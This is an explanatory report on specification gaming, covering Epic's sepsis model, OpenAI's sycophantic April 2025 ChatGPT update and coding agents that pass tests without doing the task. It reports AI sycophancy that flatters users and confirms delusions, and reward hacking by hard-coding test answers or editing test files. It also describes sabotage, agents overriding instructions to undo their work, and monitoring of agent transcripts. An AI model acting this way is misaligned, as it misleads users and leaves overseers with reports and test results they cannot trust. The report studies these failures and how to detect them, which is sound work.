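The definition of onset can determine whether a prediction counts as a success. In an invented example, a patient arrives at 8:00 with a score of 3. At noon a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The score rises to 9 at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 12:50. A researcher who takes the highest score before 12:50 will record a successful prediction with half an hour's warning, but one who takes the highest score before noon will record a miss.

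Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* for 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor might suspect sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

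| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 is of little use to a doctor because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The 0.62 closely matches the 2021 result. The 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, so on this measure the model gave doctors no help before they acted. The AUROC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.61 when the researchers excluded only scores that came after an order for fluids, but 0.53 when they excluded those that came after an order for a blood culture.

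Later that year, Ostermayer and colleagues measured the timing of the alerts directly. They studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. In 2,253 visits the patient had sepsis and the software issued an alert, but half of those alerts came after onset. The median lead time was zero minutes. Part of the delay may have come from how the hospitals displayed the alert, since staff saw it only when they opened the patient's record.

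In Houston too, the positive predictive value depended on the time window. It was 7.6% if only sepsis that developed within six hours of the alert counted, and 31.4% if sepsis at any time during the visit counted.

### A shortcut in a weak model

The first version fits the definition of specification gaming. It scored well on Epic's specification, which was to predict billed sepsis dated by a clinician's intervention, but it failed at its purpose of warning doctors early. This can also be described as a validation error, because Epic tested the model against the wrong definition of sepsis. That choice explains why nobody noticed that some of the model's accuracy came from doctors.

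It is harder to establish how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from doctors' own suspicions. Predicting sepsis before the first order is harder for any model, because it has less information. At that point the median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cutoff to the first order, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

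The comparison model had no orders to rely on and still lost 0.09, so the harder task could explain more than half of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model relied on doctors' suspicions. Epic's model was therefore both gaming its specification and not very good at predicting sepsis.

### Evidence that patients benefited

When Becker's Hospital Review asked Epic about the 2024 results, a spokesperson said other hospitals using the same model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and had reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

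The figure for deaths comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study highly prone to bias. It used billing codes to find patients with sepsis, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care had not changed.

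A trial at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland provides better evidence because it assigned emergency patients at random. One group received standard care, while the other also had an alert in the record and a notification to the emergency pharmacist (*Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results*, Becker's Hospital Review). MetroHealth reports that the second group got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. However, in a smaller study of just over 200 patients elsewhere, the model made little difference to the timing of antibiotics (The Hospitalist, 2022).

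The MetroHealth result is compatible with the Michigan ones because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion can still speed up treatment if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drug. But the trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so it can't show that the predictions themselves were useful.

### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, four months before the first Michigan results came out. It released that version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic began recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

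Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. For the cases the new version caught, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

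These alerts were live, so they could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing its output to doctors. Its AUROC was 0.89 on the definition Epic had used in training, and this did not fall when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

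Accuracy did fall, to 0.75, when Dutta and colleagues removed predictions made after the first lactate order. They nevertheless conclude that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. That seems too generous, because lactate was the first of the four orders in 47.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. But the drop may have occurred because the lactate analysis covered a sicker group, in which patients with sepsis would be harder for any model to pick out. A second measure of accuracy, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients compared, went up from 0.24 to 0.38.

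Together, the two studies suggest that Epic has repaired most of the old fault in hospitals that train version 2 on their own data. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value at the four health systems was only 13% to 26%. The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues (2026) therefore had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, though a hospital would want a warning for those patients too.

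The new definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, still depends partly on doctors. It requires signs of failing organs and a suspected infection, which researchers usually identify from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Patients whom nobody treated for an infection therefore never count as cases, however ill they were. The 2026 studies can show that the model often flags sepsis before doctors do, but not whether it finds sepsis that doctors miss. Doctors could investigate this by reviewing a random sample of records without seeing the model's scores.

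The time of onset may also be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read written versions of eight real cases and said, on average, that they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could predict that moment several hours ahead and still alert doctors later than these clinicians would have started treatment.

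### One score per patient or one per prediction

The highest AUROCs for version 2 come from judging the model once per patient. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after arriving, and the score crosses the alert threshold at hours 5, 12, 20 and 36. A common evaluation method uses only the highest prediction in the eight hours before onset, which gives one success and no false alarms. But a nurse would have seen three alerts that weren't followed by sepsis within eight hours, and then a useful one.

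Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the model's performance both per patient and per prediction on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. False alerts outnumbered true ones by about six to one per patient and 24 to one per prediction. Many hospitals mute alerts for eight hours after each one to spare their staff, which can let an early false alert block a later true one. When the researchers simulated this muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

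| Study of version 2 | Local training | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (sepsis within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (sepsis within 8 hours) |

All three studies gave lower figures per prediction, but the drop was much larger at Tufts. The lack of local training may explain some of it. The method probably matters too, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model's scores were highest early on. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour leaves out the accuracy the model gains by giving higher scores when sepsis is most likely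 to begin.

Scoring per patient can also make a model look worse. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, note that a longer stay produces more scores, which tends to raise the patient's highest score by chance. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm. In the 2024 Michigan study, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours. The old model's 0.62 may therefore be somewhat too low.

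A hospital that uses the score once, to put patients on a watch list, can reasonably judge it per patient. But if the score triggers alerts that interrupt nurses day and night, the per-prediction figures are closer to what the nurses experience.

### No official record of the fault

Epic released the first version when the legal status of such software was unclear. A December 2016 law had removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, according to the FDA. Some predictive tools then fell into what the law firm Epstein Becker Green calls a gray area. In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance on which tools it considered devices, and the list included software to predict sepsis, according to TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The new text drops most of the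 wording about urgent decisions, according to the National Law Review, but the training organisation CITI Program reports that it still lists sepsis alarms as devices.

Epic's model should therefore count as a device under the FDA's interpretation, but the agency does not appear to have authorised either version. It authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, from Prenosis, in 2024, when MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were already using others without FDA review. On 30 April 2026, the agency cleared a tool from Bayesian Health, according to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*. Suchi Saria, whose research led to that tool, told epocrates that no other cleared product monitors patients before a clinician suspects sepsis. Saria has an interest in saying so, but her statement would be plainly false if the FDA had cleared Epic's model.

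No FDA incident report or recall about the fault appears to be public, and none of the studies that exposed it relied on one. Treating the model as a medical device from the start might not have changed this, because an alert that arrives after the doctor has acted doesn't cause the kind of harm that staff would report. The fault does appear in the AI Incident Database, an unofficial public collection, but only as a press report about the 2021 study.

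Staff complaints also gave hospitals an informal signal. During the first wave of COVID-19, nurses at Michigan reported that the number of sepsis alerts felt untenable, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh reasonably attributed the surge to drift, but a count of alerts could not show how many came after a doctor's order.

Academics at a hospital that was also Epic's customer found the fault. They reported the model's low accuracy about three years after its release, and its dependence on doctors' orders in February 2024, more than five years after release. For the second finding, they only had to compare the times of every score and every order, which the hospital's records already contained.

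## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Some faults surface much faster than the one in Epic's model. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, because it had made the chatbot sycophantic.

A sycophantic model agrees with users, flatters them or approves of what they do when an honest adviser would not. It can do this without endorsing a false statement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who admits doing something wrong and is told they did what was right for them. This reply contradicts the user but still flatters them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

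### How approval became part of the reward

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. To update a model like this, OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The specification consisted of these signals and their relative weights. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

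For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

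OpenAI's account doesn't include the reward weights, but an invented example shows how such a shift could work. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The main reward favours a frank answer, but users are more likely to give a thumbs-up to a flattering one.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
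| Total if approval counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer earns a higher total reward than the frank one once approval counts for more than a third of the total. Further training then teaches the model to flatter, even though the main reward is still higher for the frank answer.

Lambert (2025), who writes about AI training, argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the new reward was probably too easy to over-optimise. He also cites the AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with thumbs ratings. Someone who has just described their business plan, for example, is a poor judge of whether praise for it is deserved.

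### What each check showed

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and adds details that the company left out.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
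| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone still found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the trial figures showed that users liked it.

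Lambert has some sympathy with that decision. New models often feel odd in ways that are hard to describe, and holding back a release on a hunch seems risky when dozens of scores look strong. But the testers complained about a specific behaviour that the company's own rules discouraged. OpenAI could have checked the complaint by having people who had not written the prompts compare a few hundred old and new answers.

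### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

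OpenAI attributes the decision to early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", but does not rank them. Public complaints were probably decisive, since the company has not reported any fall that weekend in usage or in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the measures on which the update had just done well.

A trial can show that users like a product even when many people complain about it publicly, because the trial measures an average. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them had hated the update, that would have been five million people, enough for a public outcry. A trial with 10,000 users would have included about 100 of these people, and their thumbs-downs would have lowered the approval rate by at most one percentage point.

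### Why approval could not check the training

OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in the trial, so user approval was not an independent measure. In the invented example, the flattering answer would win the trial by 90% to 50%, whatever weight the company had chosen. A good result showed that the training had raised approval, but not that the answers had become more helpful.

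How often people returned to ChatGPT was also a doubtful measure, even if OpenAI did not train on it directly. Flattery can bring people back without helping them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the study does not show that heavy use caused the harm. Even so, some of the most frequent users, who raise the usage figures most, may be doing badly.

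### Experiments on flattering answers

The argument depends on whether people rate flattery higher. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict taken from an online forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

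Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and their own likelihood of returning for more advice about 13% higher. In the live chats, flattery also made people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. One experiment also varied the tone from warm to machine-like, but this made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so the content of the replies mattered more than their friendliness.

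The alternative reply was always critical, so participants may have been punishing criticism instead of rewarding flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots in random order, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support, but no better for practical advice and new perspectives.

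More flattery does not always raise ratings, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. For some decisions they consulted a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary consumer products, and for others a version told to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. They rated the confidence-boosting version less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the choice the participant was leaning towards than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best.

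*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) fits this explanation. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. Participants rated their satisfaction with the version told to put accuracy before agreement at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. Satisfaction with the two versions told to be more sycophantic did not differ significantly from satisfaction with the default. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time and the default 59.6%. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

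Together, the experiments suggest that training on ratings would make a frank model more flattering, at least up to a point. The April update may have gone past that point for many users but not for the average person in OpenAI's trial.

Thumbs ratings from real conversations can miss harms that users haven't noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average, including when the transcript indicated that the user had adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement against their own values, often with signs of regret. The people who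 rate conversations are not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer, but the pattern makes sense because someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to complain.

### Would anyone have noticed a slower change?

Unlike nurses looking at a sepsis score, ChatGPT's users could see the fault for themselves in replies such as its absurd praise for a cereal cafe. People can recognise strong sycophancy quite reliably. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. Hundreds of millions of people had also recently used the previous version, so the change was obvious, and they could post the chatbot's replies online as evidence.

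There might have been no outcry without the sudden change. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. It adjusted the system prompt but did not replace the default model until August.

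The March version had produced a warning that looked like praise. Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, not for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. This count cannot show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or how many involved a particular version. But ratings would not have revealed such cases, because people with delusions may be pleased with a chatbot that confirms them.

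Flattery would have been even harder to notice in a model that had done it since its first release, because users would have had nothing to compare it with. The default model in Naveed and Fain's study sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of test questions, where a neutral model would average 50%, yet participants gave it the highest average scores for satisfaction and trust. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Even users who notice the flattery may not mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some people no longer trusted its judgement while others valued its support.

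Researchers have found this steadier kind of flattery by comparing models with an outside standard. Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 leading models and people answered requests for personal advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions about 48% more often. When forum readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases. This kind of test doesn't require an earlier version of the model or a user complaint.

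### What OpenAI changed, and what happened next

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when trial results looked good, and said it would put more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

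The figures from real use are a better signal than thumbs ratings because they come from a random sample of responses and do not depend on whether the user was pleased. But they may not be fully independent of the training reward, since the report does not specify whether the same grader produced both. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid the flattery that grader could detect while keeping subtler forms.

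OpenAI also began to look for harm directly. It examined a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has since let customers choose among several personalities. This respects their preferences, but it also lets people who want flattery choose more of it.

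Sycophancy remains common in newer models. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot. They found no upward trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. It describes the rise as modest overall but concentrated in particular models and types of question. A company that tested only for the extreme flattery of April 2025 could miss changes of this size.

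### No legal duty to monitor

Neither legal regime described earlier required OpenAI to monitor ChatGPT for sycophancy. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act cover only high-risk systems, a category that normally excludes general-purpose chatbots, and neither article applied yet in April 2025. The FDA's reporting rules cover medical devices, and OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as one. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, but a court can act only after someone has been harmed.

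Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm" and suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release. An audit using their measures might well have caught the April update, because it would have compared the model's answers with human judgements instead of asking users whether they were pleased. But the rule would have to cover updates as well as new models, even updates that the developer expects to be fairly subtle, as OpenAI did with this one.

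## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a programming task, writes and edits files, runs commands and decides when the work is ready. Developers of these agents rely heavily on automatic tests, which run in seconds, because people rarely have time to check everything an agent writes. A program either passes a test or fails it, so tests look like a firmer specification than the thumbs ratings that helped to make ChatGPT flattering. But tests cover only some of the cases a program will have to handle, and an agent can pass them without solving the problem.

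### How tests train and grade an agent

Suppose a shop asks an agent to write a program that calculates postage. The first kilogram costs €4 and each further kilogram €2. The tests check that parcels of 1, 3 and 5 kg cost €4, €8 and €12. A correct program calculates the price from the weight. A program written to game the tests stores those three answers in a table and returns zero for any other weight. Both programs pass every test, but when a customer posts a 2 kg parcel, the correct one charges €6 and the other charges nothing.

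Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to write a table of the answers the tests expect instead of doing the task. In a simplified version of one common method, the agent attempts a task eight times and earns a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes the tests and 0 for each that fails. If the task is hard, six honest attempts may contain mistakes and fail, while two that store the answers pass. The average reward is then 0.25. Training makes attempts that score above the average more likely and the rest less likely, so the agent becomes more likely to store answers and less likely to try to solve the task. On an easy task, the honest attempts would also pass, so the reward would not favour either approach.

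Researchers who study coding agents usually call this reward hacking. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured it during training in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open models on 1,461 hard programming problems and rewarded them mainly for passing a lenient grader. A strict grader scored the same programs but had no influence on the training, so it provided an independent check. For example, if 60% of programs passed the lenient grader and 45% passed the strict one, a quarter of the lenient passes would be unearned.

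Real training tasks can have exploitable tests too. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model on some of the coding environments that the AI company Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to game them, and it also attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent, including in the code for the study itself. The researchers had first taught the model about possible exploits, so the result doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided.

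### How often agents game their tests

One way to count gaming accurately is to use tests that an honest agent cannot pass. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems, does this by putting one wrong answer in each test file. If the postage tests wrongly required €13 for a 5 kg parcel, every correct program would fail. An honest agent would submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, so an agent that passes has almost always gamed the tests.

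Developers now publish similar measurements in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included an evaluation of reward hacking. The web page *Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later results for Claude Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to game them.

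| Impossible task | Model | Gamed without the instruction | Gamed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better on every measure, but it still gamed one coding problem in five when explicitly told not to. Opus 4.6 gamed the computer-use tasks more often with the instruction than without it. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives customers little reason to rely on such an instruction.

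These rates would be misleading estimates for ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass the tests honestly. *SpecBench* (2026) comes closer to real projects, with 30 large tasks that range from programs for reading data files to the core of an operating system. The tests that agents can see check one feature at a time, while hidden tests check that the features work together. Some agents built features that worked alone but did not share information, like an online shop whose basket and checkout each pass their tests even though the checkout never receives the basket. Others stored the answers to the visible tests in tables, which is plainly gaming. The disconnected features could also be poor engineering.

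Commercial coding agents also game tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. They observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI.

Small details of the set-up can greatly change how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used problems from ImpossibleBench and told every agent not to special-case the tests. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% did so anyway. When the instructions included a sentence explaining that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without that sentence. Customers write their own instructions, so the rate a developer measures before release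 may not apply to any customer.

Models also often suspect that a task is a test, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this suspicion may be more common than the company believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it reports. A low rate of gaming is itself a specification that models can game, so a developer that trains models to meet it needs to check the result on tasks it didn't use in training.

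### Passed tests, accepted code, complaints and defects

After release, the easiest signal to collect is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes the customer's tests. This pass rate leaves out everything the tests do not cover. It is also close to the measure the agent trained on, as thumbs-up ratings were for ChatGPT. If the agent can edit the test file, the pass rate is even less informative.

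Hidden tests help, but they can miss gaming. Suppose an agent meets the faulty demand for €13 by writing a program that overcharges for 5 kg parcels and prices every other weight correctly. The program would pass hidden tests for 2 and 7 kg. Even when a hidden test fails, that alone does not show whether the agent gamed the task or made an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues found that adding hidden tests brought only a minimal improvement over having a language model judge the work.

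Providers can also measure how much of the code their customers accept into a project. This comes closer to a human judgement, but a busy programmer may accept code because it passed the tests, in which case acceptance adds no information beyond the test results. Acceptance also leaves out how the agent behaved, and the final code might look acceptable even if the agent ignored what it was told. *why do models task game* (2026) describes models that overrode explicit instructions to undo their work, or carried on improving a piece of code after being told that the matter was closed.

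User complaints can arrive quickly. On 1 October 2026, the day after Google unveiled Gemini 4 with high benchmark scores, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported claims that the model did poorly in real use. Google defended its performance. Such complaints show a gap between scores and experience, but the cause could be gamed benchmarks, harder tasks or users' high expectations. They also depend on someone being unhappy. A customer who pays no postage is unlikely to complain, and one who pays €1 too much may never notice.

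Later defects are the most independent of these signals because they show what happened when people used the program, but they can take a long time to appear. If the shop sold only 1, 3 and 5 kg boxes, the table of stored answers would work until the shop introduced a 2 kg box. By then, other programmers and agents might have edited the same files, and tracing the fault to its author would require a record of who wrote what. Defect counts also need to be compared with those for human-written code, since people make mistakes too. Another difficulty is that the customer has the bug reports while the provider has the model, a split that providers of high-risk systems also face under the EU AI Act.

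### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records the task, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the changes it made. If the agent writes a table of test answers into its code, a reviewer can see it in the transcript that same day, even if every test passes. Few providers could pay people to read every transcript, so another language model usually has to read them first. Gabor and colleagues found a language model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases.

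Measuring cheating requires a definition that settles ambiguous cases. Vaid counted code as cheating if it named specific test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest. Another researcher could reasonably define cheating differently and report a different rate from the same transcripts.

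Vaid's method of counting cheats would also suit a provider. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others, without knowing which experimental group each submission came from. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flagged submissions were real cheats. After Vaid revised the program, the share rose to at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. Because the readers were themselves language models, they could have shared a blind spot that the random sample would not reveal.

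Gaming may be much rarer in real use than in these experiments, which makes it harder to find. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks a month and games the tests in 1,000 of them, and an automated reviewer catches 90% of the gamed tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 gamed tasks and 990 honest ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The other 100 gamed tasks would be among the 98,110 it did not flag, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks would contain about one of them. To estimate how many gamed tasks the reviewer missed, the provider would need a much larger sample, or could concentrate on the kinds of task where agents are most likely to game the tests.

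Developers have published few results from this kind of monitoring in customers' work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has an appendix on monitoring, but it covers the company's internal use of its models. It describes automated review after the fact, measures that block some actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives monitoring after launch less than a page. The heading pairs it with "account enforcement", which suggests that it mainly targets customers who misuse the model rather than poor work by the model.

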